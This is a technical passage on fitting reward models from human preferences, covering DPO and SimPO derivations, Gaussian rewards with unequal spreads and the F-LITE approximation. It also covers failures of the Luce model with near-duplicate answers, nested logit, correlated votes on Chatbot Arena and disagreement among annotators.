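So far, the fitted reward has been a separate function. To improve a language model with it, engineers usually train the model to earn a high reward while staying close to a reference model π_ref, typically the version trained on demonstrations. They maximise

expected reward − τ × KL(π, π_ref)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy π has moved from the reference, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. This resembles the entropy bonus that led to the softmax earlier, and the solution is a softmax weighted by the reference probabilities:

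π(a | x) = π_ref(a | x) exp(r(x, a)/τ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It runs over all possible answers, so nobody can compute it directly.

*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, avoids both the separate reward model and the sum. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, a) = τ ln(π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)) + τ ln Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another. If an annotator prefers a to b, the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

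−ln σ(τ ln(π_θ(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)) − τ ln(π_θ(b | x) / π_ref(b | x)))

where σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)). The parameters θ are now those of the language model itself. This is the same likelihood as before, with the log-ratio of two policies in place of the reward. The term with Z(x) also cancels in the Luce and Plackett-Luce formulas, so the substitution works for best-of-K picks and rankings too.

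In the running example, if the reference model gives each answer a probability of 1/3 and τ = 1, the best policy for rewards of 2, 1 and 0 has probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The logarithms of their ratios to 1/3 are 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31, which are one unit apart, like the rewards. The substitution is exact as long as the language model can represent the best policy for each reward function considered.

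DPO has the same problem with an option that always wins. If annotators prefer A to C every time, the loss keeps falling as the probability of C approaches zero. The penalty meant to keep the policy close to the reference does not prevent this at any value of τ, because τ only rescales the log-ratios. The loss also depends only on the difference between log-ratios, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. For example, if the probability of A falls from 1/3 to 0.20 and that of C from 1/3 to 0.01, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A to C rises from 50% to 95%, while B receives the remaining 79%.

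Another method, SimPO (simple preference optimisation), drops the reference model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) shows that it follows from the same steps if we replace the penalty with the entropy bonus. The reward is then a constant times the log-probability of the answer, plus a term that cancels. SimPO also divides the log-probability by the answer's length and requires the preferred answer to win by a fixed margin. Neither change follows from the derivation, and Çağatan and Akgün describe both as practical fixes.

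SimPO works well on a fixed set of comparisons, so they tested whether the entropy bonus could also replace the reference model when a language model generates new summaries during training and a separate reward model scores them. At 2.8 billion parameters, no version with the entropy bonus beat the starting model, while training with the usual penalty was stable and effective. A 1-billion-parameter model improved at a low learning rate, but about as much without the bonus as with it. They ran each configuration only once, so some of the differences between model sizes may be due to chance.

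## Gaussian rewards with unequal uncertainty

The likelihoods fitted so far give each option one reward and add noise of the same size to all of them. But polarising options, which Nagpal discusses, have more variable rewards than others. Suppose C, the worst answer in the running example, is now an unconventional answer that some physicians admire and others reject. We can describe its reward by a mean μ(C) and a spread σ(C), the standard deviation from one pick to the next. Statisticians call rewards with different spreads *heteroscedastic*.

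If options A, B and C have independent Gaussian rewards with means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, the expert picks them with probabilities 0.73, 0.22 and 0.05. If C's standard deviation rises to 3, the probabilities become 0.58, 0.18 and 0.24. The expert now picks C more often than B, although B has the higher mean reward. The larger standard deviation makes both very high and very low rewards more likely for C. The high ones lead the expert to pick C more often, while the low ones have little effect because C would rarely have been picked anyway.

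Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, attribute such differences to *hidden context*, anything that affects an annotator's judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Information about a grant for low-income students is very valuable to some users and a minor nuisance to the rest, so its reward varies widely if the input doesn't include the user's income.

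### Why there is no simple formula

For independent Gaussian rewards, the integral used earlier for Gumbel noise becomes

P(a is best) = ∫ (1/σ(a)) φ((t − μ(a))/σ(a)) ∏_{b≠a} Φ((t − μ(b))/σ(b)) dt

Here φ is the density of a standard Gaussian and t is the reward of option a. Unlike the Gumbel product, a product of Gaussian distribution functions does not simplify, even if all the spreads are equal. With only two options, however, Thurstone's formula applies. If the rewards are correlated, we need an integral with one dimension for each of the other options.

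This limited what economists could do with Gaussian rewards. In *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, Hausman and Wise (1978) fitted a model with correlated rewards and varying tastes to commuters' choices of how to travel to central Washington, D.C. Its predictions differed substantially from those of the logit. They used three alternatives and described models with four or five as quite feasible.

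### Drawing rewards or integrating

The most direct method is Monte Carlo, which draws many reward vectors and counts how often each option has the highest reward. With 1,000 draws, the standard error for C's probability of 0.24 is about 0.014. The method also works for correlated rewards, but it is awkward for training. If an option never wins, its estimated probability is zero, and the log-likelihood is minus infinity if the expert chose that option. The share of wins also changes in jumps as the means change, so it has no useful gradient.

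Large choice sets need many draws because a typical probability among n options is only about 1/n. Menet and colleagues let the number of draws grow with n². This is cautious, since 100n draws are enough to estimate a probability of 1/n to within about 10%.

If the rewards are independent, we can instead calculate the integral above numerically. At each value of t, we multiply the distribution functions of all the options once, then, for each option, divide out its own factor. To keep the error below 1/n, the number of values of t must grow slightly faster than n, so the total work grows slightly faster than n².

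Real rewards are often correlated, but Menet and colleagues show that any unbiased method must in general read the whole covariance matrix, which has n² entries. They therefore assume independence and accept some bias. When rewards are positively correlated, this assumption overstates how high the best reward is likely to be, and in their examples it makes the probabilities too even. Near-identical options are an extreme case (see the next section).

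### F-LITE step by step

LITE stands for "linear-time independence-based estimators". The faster of its two versions, F-LITE, replaces the random reward of the best rival with a fixed threshold κ that is the same for every option. An option's estimated probability of being best is then its probability of exceeding the threshold:

q(a) = Φ((μ(a) − κ)/σ(a))

Since exactly one option is best, we choose κ so that these probabilities add up to 1. Raising κ always lowers the sum, so we can find κ by bisection, starting from one value that is too low and one that is too high. The table shows values for means of 2, 1 and 0 and spreads of 1, 1 and 3.

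| Threshold κ | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 1.883 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Exact probabilities | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

F-LITE correctly ranks C above B but underestimates A by about 0.04. Each trial value of κ requires one pass through the options, and the number of trials grows very slowly with n.

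The approximation is better for large choice sets, where the highest reward varies less from draw to draw. With only two options, the condition that the probabilities add up to 1 gives

q(A) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / (σ(A) + σ(B)))

Thurstone's formula, which is exact for pairs, has √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) in the denominator. If A's mean reward is 4 higher than B's and both standard deviations are 1, the exact probability of picking B is 0.23%, but F-LITE gives 2.3%. We should therefore use Thurstone's formula for pairs.

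Like the softmax probabilities, those of F-LITE maximise expected reward plus a bonus for randomness:

Σ_a [p(a) μ(a) + σ(a) φ(Φ⁻¹(p(a)))]

As in the softmax derivation, the derivative must be the same for every option at the maximum. The derivative here is μ(a) − σ(a) Φ⁻¹(p(a)). Setting it equal to a common value κ and solving for p(a) gives the F-LITE formula. The bonus is now larger for options with a wider spread.

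The more accurate version, A-LITE, replaces the single threshold with a Gaussian whose quartiles match those of the best rival's reward. It takes longer than the other version, but its running time grows with n at the same rate.

### Gradients for training

To train a reward model, we need to know how the probabilities change with the means and spreads. Let h(a) = φ((μ(a) − κ)/σ(a))/σ(a), and let H be the sum of h over all the options. For F-LITE,

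∂q(a)/∂μ(b) = h(a) (1[a = b] − h(b)/H)

∂q(a)/∂σ(b) = ∂q(a)/∂μ(b) × (κ − μ(b))/σ(b)

where 1[a = b] is 1 if a and b are the same option and 0 otherwise. The terms with H appear because κ has to move to keep the sum at 1.

Suppose the expert picks C in the example. The gradient of ln q(C) is (−0.21, −0.14, +0.35) for the three means and (+0.02, −0.13, +0.22) for the three spreads. Training on this pick therefore raises C's mean and spread, while training on a pick of A or B lowers both. For an option whose mean is above the threshold, the mean and spread move in opposite directions, because a wider spread makes a likely winner less likely to win.

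### Errors and running times

Menet and colleagues measured accuracy by the *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities. The distance in the example above is 0.04, or 4%. The table shows average distances in percent. The rewards in the first column are independent, with random means and spreads. The other columns use correlated rewards that arise when an algorithm searches for the best input to an unknown function. EST and VAPOR are earlier approximations.

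| Method | Independent rewards | Random curves | Random surfaces | Drop-wave test function | Quadcopter controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EST | 11.5 | 45.6 | 15.1 | 5.2 | 14.3 |
| VAPOR | 9.9 | 37.0 | 15.7 | 5.7 | 17.2 |
| F-LITE | 4.7 | 13.7 | 10.9 | 4.9 | 11.1 |
| A-LITE | 3.8 | 14.1 | 7.5 | 4.3 | 8.7 |
| One-dimensional integral | 0 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 3.9 | 9.0 |

The integral's error is zero in the first column because it was the reference there. In the other columns, its error comes from ignoring correlation, which also causes much of LITE's error.

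The largest speed comparison used 10,000 options and an 800-step search, with the probabilities recalculated at each step. Menet and colleagues estimated that the one-dimensional integral would take about 21 days on one graphics processor, while LITE took about 30 seconds. They could not check LITE's accuracy at this size because the reference calculation would have taken too long.

These results do not measure how well LITE would work as a training likelihood. Total variation mostly reflects errors in large probabilities, whereas the log-likelihood is very sensitive to errors in small ones. In the two-option example with a lead of 4, F-LITE's total variation error is only 2%, but its loss when the expert picks B is 3.8 instead of the correct 6.1.

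### Can picks separate a high mean from a wide spread?

Suppose an expert prefers A to B in 76% of comparisons. Rewards with means of 2 for A and 1 for B, both with a standard deviation of 1, explain this. So do means of 3.24 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 and 3. In both cases, the gap between the means is 0.71 times √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²). The data determine only this ratio, however often the expert compares A and B.

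Picks from a single larger set have the same problem. In the F-LITE example, we can replace C's mean of 0 and spread of 3 with a mean of 1 and a spread of 1.41 without changing any of the three probabilities. Choices from a different set can distinguish the two descriptions. Against B alone, C wins 38% of the time under the first and 50% under the second.

Comparisons among several options can therefore show that the spreads are unequal. With means of 2, 1 and 0 and spreads of 1, 1 and 3, the expert prefers A to B 76% of the time, B to C 62% and A to C 74%. A Luce model fitted to the first two percentages predicts 84% for the third. But the three percentages do not determine the spreads. Means of 2.21, 0.95 and 0 with spreads of 1.78, 0 and 3 produce the same percentages, even though B's reward is now certain. When all three options are available, the expert picks B 18% of the time in the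 first case and 15% in the second, and detecting this difference would take around a thousand picks.

K options have K means and K spreads. Two of these 2K numbers only set the zero point and unit of the reward scale, which leaves 2K − 2 unknowns. Comparing every pair gives K(K − 1)/2 probabilities. Three options therefore give too few probabilities, three for four unknowns, while four options give six for six unknowns.

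Preference data for language models usually contain far less than this. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, note that most prompts in their training data have only one distinct pair of answers. Annotators compare answers only within a prompt, so multiplying that prompt's rewards and noise by the same positive number leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. A reward model can separate mean from spread only by assuming that similar texts have similar means and spreads.

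### Reward models that learn a spread

Menet and colleagues proposed training a heteroscedastic reward model on expert picks but left this to future work. Other groups have trained such models, one before LITE appeared, but they used choices between two options and so did not need LITE.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a language model to output a mean and a spread for each answer, using Thurstone's formula as the likelihood. Their data mixed comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness without labeling which was which. Differences in mean reward accounted for 89% of the variation in reward when they trained only on helpfulness and 77% when they trained only on harmlessness, but 53% when they trained on the mixture. The learned spreads therefore reflected the conflict between the two standards.

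They also tested the model on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Ranking answers by the new model's mean reward raised this rate to 31%, but ranking them by the reward they exceed with 99% probability lowered it to 20%. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. A version that allowed non-Gaussian distributions did better than the Gaussian one, with a rate of 13%.

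*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) combines Gaussian rewards with the Bradley-Terry model. The method draws the difference between two rewards from a Gaussian many times, converts each draw to a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and averages the probabilities. Averaging smooth probabilities avoids the jumps that come from counting wins. The model scored 84.2% on RewardBench, the forerunner of RewardBench 2, compared with 82.9% for Bradley-Terry and 84.8% for an average of five Bradley-Terry models.

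Sun and colleagues found that the fitted spread was a poor measure of uncertainty, because its size matters only relative to the gaps between the means. They instead used the average overlap between an answer's reward distribution and those of other answers. This measure rose as they reversed more of the training labels, up to half, and then fell. When they subtracted it from the reward while training a language model, performance kept improving for longer and reached a higher peak than with Bradley-Terry.

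*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests most directly whether pairs are enough. Its Gaussian model, trained on pairs alone, performed about as well as Bradley-Terry. On RewardBench, the Gaussian model scored 73.2% and Bradley-Terry 71.7% after training on MultiPref, and 78.7% and 79.4% after training on HelpSteer3. The fitted means and spreads were strongly correlated, which suggests that the model had not learned to separate them.

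The proposed remedy is to add two yes-or-no labels per answer, one for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. If C exceeds a threshold of 0 half the time and a threshold of 2 a quarter of the time, its Gaussian must have a mean of 0 and a spread of about 3. With these labels, the RewardBench scores rose to 78–82% for MultiPref and 80–84% for HelpSteer3, and the correlation between mean and spread weakened.

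Part of this gain may come from new information in the labels about which answers were good. A separate reward model or language model judges supplied the labels, and Fang and colleagues' main comparison did not give the Bradley-Terry model the same information. On a second benchmark, two of the three models trained with labels on MultiPref scored below Bradley-Terry. Each label also came from a single external score rather than repeated human judgements, so the fitted spread may partly reflect how hard that score was to predict.

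Statements about the strength of a preference can also help identify the noise scale. Khorasani and colleagues let the scale vary between prompts and assume that the margins are known in units of reward. If the margins are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit them exactly, and the scale remains undetermined. If the last margin is 1 instead, no set of rewards fits all three, and the mismatch determines the scale, provided we know the model's score for each comparison. Annotators' labels do not supply those scores directly, so this result does not guarantee that the training method Khorasani and colleagues propose finds the true noise. Their best method won 65–68% of comparisons against ordinary DPO, but it also used margins and corrected for answer length, so the learned scale may not be responsible.

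The noise may instead depend on who is judging. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) gives each annotator a scale based on their characteristics. The scale can be negative for an annotator who tends to prefer the worse answer.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and fitted a mean and a spread for each outcome. Their data were better suited to separating mean from spread because the same outcome can be compared with many others. The fit was better for larger language models, which they interpret as more coherent preferences, but a good fit does not show that the individual spreads are correct.

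### Training a language model to represent the probability of maximality

When the options are all possible texts or proteins, even F-LITE is too slow because it has to visit every option. There are more possible proteins of 100 amino acids than atoms in the observable universe. Menet, Terzić and colleagues (2025), in *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, avoid visiting every option by training a language model to generate each candidate with roughly the probability that it is the best one. Their method, ToSFiT, learns from measured rewards rather than an expert's choices.

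The language model first generates some candidates, and an experiment or simulation measures their rewards. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a mean μ and a spread σ for any candidate, learns from these measurements. The language model's probabilities π are then adjusted by gradient steps to increase

Σ_a π(a) [μ(a) + σ(a) √(−2 ln π(a))]

The second term favours uncertain candidates that the model rarely generates. We can estimate the gradient from a small batch of generated candidates, so we never need the full list. The updated model then generates new candidates to measure, and the cycle repeats.

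VAPOR uses the same objective. The probabilities that maximise it only approximate each option's chance of being the best. For means of 2, 1 and 0 and spreads of 1, 1 and 3, they are about 0.49, 0.17 and 0.34, which favours the most uncertain option more than F-LITE does.

The experiments used language models with up to 8 billion parameters to write answers to frequently asked questions, find heat-stable proteins and design quantum circuits. Over 25 runs per task, the method found good candidates with fewer measurements than seven alternatives, including evolutionary search and standard reinforcement learning. It depended on a good starting point, and the results were much worse when the prompt for the circuit task left out the number of qubits. Large gradient steps helped at first, but the language model then lost what it had learned in pretraining and stopped improving.

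## Where the Luce formula misdescribes choices

The Gaussian methods of the previous section allow unequal spreads, but most of them give every option independent noise. That is a mistake when two options are nearly the same. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus, and the bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. We expect the commuter to drive half the time, as before, and to split the other trips between the two buses. But under IIA the odds of driving over taking the red bus must stay at 1, so the Luce model gives each option a probability of 1/3. Independent Gaussian rewards with equal means and spreads give the same answer.

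The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book, using the example of two recordings of the same piece of music. The objection applies to the assumption of independent noise, not to reward maximisation. If the two buses' rewards rise and fall together, apart from a tiny difference that decides between them, a person who maximises reward still drives half the time.

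### How near-copies distort fitted rewards

Pitis considers a language model that chooses among ten paraphrases of one answer and a single distinct answer, all with the same reward. The softmax gives the paraphrases a total probability of about 91% and the distinct answer 9%. Fitting rewards to an expert's picks instead underrates the paraphrases. If the expert likes both answers equally and picks one of the paraphrases half the time, each paraphrase gets 5% of the picks, and its fitted reward is ln 10, or about 2.3, below that of the distinct answer.

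*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows that the Luce model can give an unpopular answer the highest reward when a choice set contains similar answers. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer one kind of answer, 40% prefer another, and nobody cares which of two answers of the same kind they get. If a choice set contains two answers of the popular kind and one of the other, the three answers get 30%, 30% and 40% of the picks. The Luce model then gives the unpopular answer the higher reward, by ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.29. With one answer of each kind, the picks split 60% to 40%, and the model correctly gives the popular answer the higher reward.

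In general, the fit gives the unpopular kind the higher reward when the popular kind's share of the options, averaged over the sets that contain both kinds, exceeds its share of the picks. In a pair with one option of each kind, the popular kind's share of the options is always one half, so it needs only a majority of the picks to get the higher reward. In one simulation by Xu and colleagues, the starting language model wrote the popular kind of answer 80% of the time. Among sets of four that contained both kinds, 66% of the options were of the popular kind, but they got only 60% of the picks. The trained model wrote the unpopular kind almost every time, and DPO failed in the same way.

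They also trained a real reward model on answers to one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, asking for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. When each of the 800 training queries offered one answer from each model, the reward model predicted the simulated choice on about 70% of new pairs. When each query offered one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, its accuracy fell below 50%. The three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the picks, about 23% each, so the single short answer was picked most often, at 30%. The experiment used one question and no human annotators, so it demonstrates the mechanism but not how often it occurs in practice.

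Xu and colleagues suggest converting each pick from a larger set into several pairwise choices, though they did not test this. It would not help in their own example, where the unpopular answer beats each popular one in 40% of the records and loses to it in 30%. The fitted reward would again be 0.29 higher for the unpopular answer, when it should be lower. Full rankings would help, because 60% of annotators rank each popular answer above the unpopular one. Splitting these rankings into pairs recovers the correct odds of 1.5. The Plackett-Luce likelihood also puts the popular answers first but estimates odds of 2, so the simpler pairwise method is more accurate here.

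Some methods fail even when each choice is between only two answers. *Inclusive learning* uses the logarithm of a language model's own probability for an answer as its reward. Suppose annotators prefer one idea to another 60% of the time, and there are 10 ways to write the first idea and 100 ways to write the second. The fitted model makes each version of the first idea 1.5 times as probable as each version of the second, so it produces the first idea only 15/115, or 13%, of the time. Since long answers have more paraphrases than short ones, Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long answers.

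### Nests and correlated noise

The *nested logit*, which McFadden published in 1978, groups similar options into nests. The chooser first picks a nest N and then an option within it. With β = 1, the formulas are

P(a | N) = exp(r(a)/λ_N) / Σ_{b in N} exp(r(b)/λ_N)

V(N) = λ_N ln Σ_{b in N} exp(r(b)/λ_N)

P(N) = exp(V(N)) / Σ_M exp(V(M))

where M runs over all the nests and P(a) = P(N) P(a | N). The number λ_N lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the options in the nest are more alike. If every λ_N is 1, we get the Luce model back.

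For Pitis's eleven answers, we put the ten paraphrases in one nest and the distinct answer in another. The paraphrases' total probability is 91% when λ = 1, 76% when λ = 0.5 and 56% when λ = 0.1, and it approaches 50% as λ approaches 0. When only two options from the same nest are available, the odds of choosing the better one are exp(gap/λ), where gap is the difference in their rewards. A gap of 1 gives the better option a probability of 0.73 if the two options are unrelated, but 0.88 if they share a nest with λ = 0.5.

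The analyst has to choose the nests, however, and IIA still holds within each one. Commuters' options fall into obvious groups, but texts are harder to group because two can share their facts and differ in tone, or the reverse. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) suggests clustering answers by common features before fitting, but warns that near-copies (clones) could remain among the clusters. Pitis regards training language models with nested preferences as an open problem.

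With correlated Gaussian rewards, the analyst does not have to sort the options into groups. If driving and the two buses have equal means and spreads, and only the buses' rewards are correlated, the probability of driving rises from 0.33 at a correlation of 0 to 0.38 at 0.5 and 0.45 at 0.9, and approaches 0.5 as the correlation approaches 1. But 100 options have 4,950 correlations, and LITE cannot speed up the calculation because it ignores them. Pairwise choices also cannot determine all the correlations, so the analyst must base them on something known in advance, such as shared features.

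### Millions of votes on chatbots

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare anonymous answers from two language models, and its ranking uses one Bradley-Terry score per model. Many of these models are near-copies, such as two versions of GPT-4 released a few months apart. If their rewards are correlated, the noise partly cancels in a direct comparison, so the better version should win more often than the scores imply. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on 1.8 million votes. They replaced the Bradley-Terry formula with

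log-odds of i over j = k × (score of i − score of j)

and estimated a separate multiplier k for each kind of relation, with k = 1 for unrelated models.

| Relation between the two models | Multiplier k | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 |
| Different generations from one lab | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 |

For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 votes that were not ties, but their results against other models implied 60.3%. If the noise for unrelated models is uncorrelated, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a noise correlation of about 0.47 between versions. Votes on newer models a year later gave similar but less certain estimates. Votes were also more decisive between models whose answers resembled each other in wording or formatting.

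The practical effect depends on how the scores are used. On held-out votes, the predicted log-odds between related models were about 9% too close to zero, which matters to a lab that wants to know how often a new version beats the old one. The ranking hardly changed when Bakshi and colleagues corrected for relatedness, because about 89% of votes compare unrelated models. The correction improved predictions on the same data, mostly by modelling ties better, but the team could not establish that it improves head-to-head odds for later releases.

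The votes do not show why pairs of related models differ from other pairs. Correlated noise in each vote would explain the pattern, but so would stable differences in how voters value qualities that related models share. Arena shows only two answers at a time, so it cannot test the bus example directly. In PRISM, a data set in which 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen, ratings of related models rose and fell together, as expected if the noise is correlated. But when Bakshi and colleagues treated the ratings as choices, the shift expected from Debreu's example was clear for only one pair, Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

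The evidence is weaker for reward models, which score an answer to a single prompt rather than a model across many prompts. In a data set of human preferences between summaries, comparisons between two outputs of the same model had a multiplier of 1.17, but the effect was not clear in the training portion alone.

### One reward for experts who disagree

When experts disagree, a single fitted reward may not represent any of them. As we saw from the gradient, the best fit predicts as many wins for each option as the data contain. So if experts compare every pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks the options by their average win rates. Voting theorists call this the *Borda count*, and Siththaranjan and colleagues connected it to reward models.

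Near-copies can also distort a fit to pairwise choices if the experts disagree. Suppose 70% of physicians rank surgery first, then a drug, then waiting, and 30% rank the drug first, then waiting, then surgery. Surgery wins 70% of its comparisons. The drug wins 30% against surgery and 100% against waiting, an average of 65%, so surgery gets the highest fitted reward. If we add a second version of waiting, with check-ups on a slightly different schedule, the drug's average rises to 77% and it overtakes surgery, although no physician has changed their mind about either.

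*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* describes a case study in which near-copies cause problems for standard preference training, but adds that it does not show how common they are in practice. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a policy trained on synthetic preferences over two options almost always chose the one that the majority preferred. When the data included a third option, the trained policy almost always chose the other of the original two. A different voting rule, the maximal lottery, chose the majority's favourite both times.

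It seems safer to pool experts who share most of their values. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia study this case with rewards that are linear in d features. Each teacher's weights are a common set of weights plus independent random noise, and each teacher acts optimally for their own weights. Because rewards are linear, a policy that matches the teachers' average features earns the same reward under the common weights as following a teacher chosen at random. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, this reward is below the best policy's by at most a constant times dσ.

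That gap does not shrink to zero as the number of teachers grows, and in the worst case no method can do better. Noothigattu and colleagues prove this with three actions. The first scores 0.5 on both of two features. The second scores 1 on one feature and slightly below 0 on the other, and the third has those scores swapped. If the common reward weighs the features equally, the first action is best. But teachers whose weights happen to favour one feature strongly enough choose the action that scores 1 on it, and with suitable numbers each action gets exactly a third of the choices.

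Noothigattu and colleagues add two more features to construct a second common reward that makes a different action best but produces the same one-third shares. Even unlimited data could not distinguish the two rewards, and a Luce model would rate all three actions equal. This is a worst case. For single choices, they also give a method that finds the best action whenever the data determine it, under strict assumptions that include knowing the features.

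Disagreement can also produce cycles. If a third of experts rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. No single reward can match these preferences. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair, so its average loss is 0.057 higher than if it predicted the true percentages.

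*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) examines how this depends on the features a reward model can use. It splits the excess loss exactly into two parts. The *embedding loss* arises when the features cannot distinguish answers that experts treat differently. The *agreement cost* arises when no reward can match the preferences that remain visible. In the cycle, a reward model that can distinguish all three answers has an agreement cost of 0.057 and no embedding loss. If the model cannot distinguish A from C, the preferences that remain visible are even odds, so the agreement cost is zero and the embedding loss is 0.057.

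Dong and colleagues conclude that richer features can make the total worse. In experiments with synthetic preferences, joke ratings and sushi rankings, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as they added features, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. But if each larger set of features contains the smaller one, adding features cannot worsen the best achievable fit to the same preferences, because the reward model can ignore them. A rise in the total must then come from restrictions on the reward or from imperfect fitting. Separating the embedding loss from the agreement cost is still useful, since a high agreement cost means that better features will not fix the problem.

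An analyst can instead fit separate rewards to groups of experts, or let the reward depend on who is choosing, but this requires several picks per person or information about the experts. Another option is to drop the single reward and model each pair's win probability with a model that allows cycles. On the Arena votes, Bakshi and colleagues found that such models predicted new votes hardly any better than plain scores.

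### Errors that follow a pattern

The Luce model allows only for mistakes that average out. Suppose a confident tone adds 2 to the reward the expert perceives for C, the wrong answer in the running example. The expert then acts on rewards of 2, 1 and 2 and picks C 42% of the time, as often as A. More picks of this kind would make us more certain of the wrong rewards.

If the analyst suspects the cause, a partial remedy is to add a term for it:

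apparent reward = r(x, a) + c × tone(a)

We estimate c along with r and leave the extra term out when we use the reward. Chatbot Arena does something similar for the length and formatting of answers. The correction works only if tone varies separately from quality, so that the data include confident answers that are right and hesitant ones that are wrong. The analyst must also decide whether tone is a source of error or something the experts rightly value, since this can't be determined from their picks.

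Some people may not add up the merits of an option at all. In Amos Tversky's 1972 theory of *elimination by aspects*, a person selects one desirable feature at a time and discards every option that lacks it. The red and blue buses are kept or discarded together, so the theory sensibly predicts that adding a blue bus draws riders from the red bus rather than from the car. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported in 1982 that people choose an option more often when the set also contains a clearly inferior version of it. As we saw earlier, no random utility model can reproduce this *attraction effect*.

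Kornbrot (1978), in *Theoretical and empirical comparison of Luce's choice model and logistic Thurstone model*, tested what happens when people have a reason to err in one direction. Two students heard tones at eight loudness levels, half a decibel apart, and pressed a key from 1 to 8 to identify each one. In the neutral condition they earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 2 for any error. In the biased condition they lost 9 points for overestimating and 1 for underestimating. Each student completed at least 2,000 trials per condition.

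In Luce's model for this task, the probability of a response is proportional to its similarity to the tone multiplied by a general tendency to give that response. Thurstone's model places the tones on a line with random noise and divides the line into eight regions. Both models have 14 free parameters. The table shows the chi-squared measure of misfit, and its last column gives the value that a correct model would exceed 5% of the time.

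| Student and condition | Luce | Thurstone, logistic | Thurstone, Gaussian | 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D.P., neutral | 56.9 | 36.7 | 40.4 | 43.8 |
| D.J., neutral | 52.6 | 29.1 | 31.6 | 32.7 |
| D.P., biased | 289.0 | 21.9 | 32.1 | 35.2 |
| D.J., biased | 245.5 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 31.4 |

Luce's model failed badly once the payoffs were uneven, while Thurstone's fitted in every case. Kornbrot attributes this to the order of the tones, which is built into Thurstone's model but not into Luce's. The experiment involved only two people, who sorted sounds into categories rather than picking the best option. Yellott had shown that when people pick the option that ranks highest on some scale, the logistic version of Thurstone's model is equivalent to Luce's. The result is therefore more relevant to annotators who rate answers from one to five stars than to those who choose between answers. For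 star ratings, it suggests using a model that accounts for the order of the stars.

These tests all concern choices or ratings from a known list. Demonstrations are harder to test because their choice sets are usually unknown.

### When IIA is reasonable, and how to check it

IIA is most plausible when the options are clearly distinct and the picks come from one expert or from experts with similar standards. The Arena votes support it for unrelated models. Bakshi and colleagues compared the log-odds from direct votes between two models with the log-odds implied by those models' results against shared opponents. For unrelated models, direct log-odds rose by 0.99 for each unit of implied log-odds, close to the 1 that the Bradley-Terry model predicts. IIA is also convenient because you can add or remove options without recalculating the odds between the others.

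Pitis suggests checking directly whether the odds between two options change when other options are added or removed. Smaller changes take more picks to detect. In the bus example, the odds of driving over the red bus rise from 1 to 2, and about 160 independent picks from each choice set would give an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% level. In the earlier table of six rankings, the odds of A over B rise only from 3 to 3.5, and we would need about 3,900 picks from each set.

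A good test of IIA adds a near-copy of one option and keeps the context fixed, because adding an unrelated option may not reveal a violation. Bakshi and colleagues asked four language models to judge sets of three answers and compared the effect of adding a near-copy with that of adding an unrelated answer of similar strength. Pooled over 200 prompts, the near-copy raised the odds of choosing the uncopied answer over the copied one by about 10%. Within individual prompts, the average effect was only 3% and could have been due to chance. Part of the pooled effect may therefore come from related models doing well and badly on the same prompts, which can produce such an effect even if every individual choice satisfies IIA.

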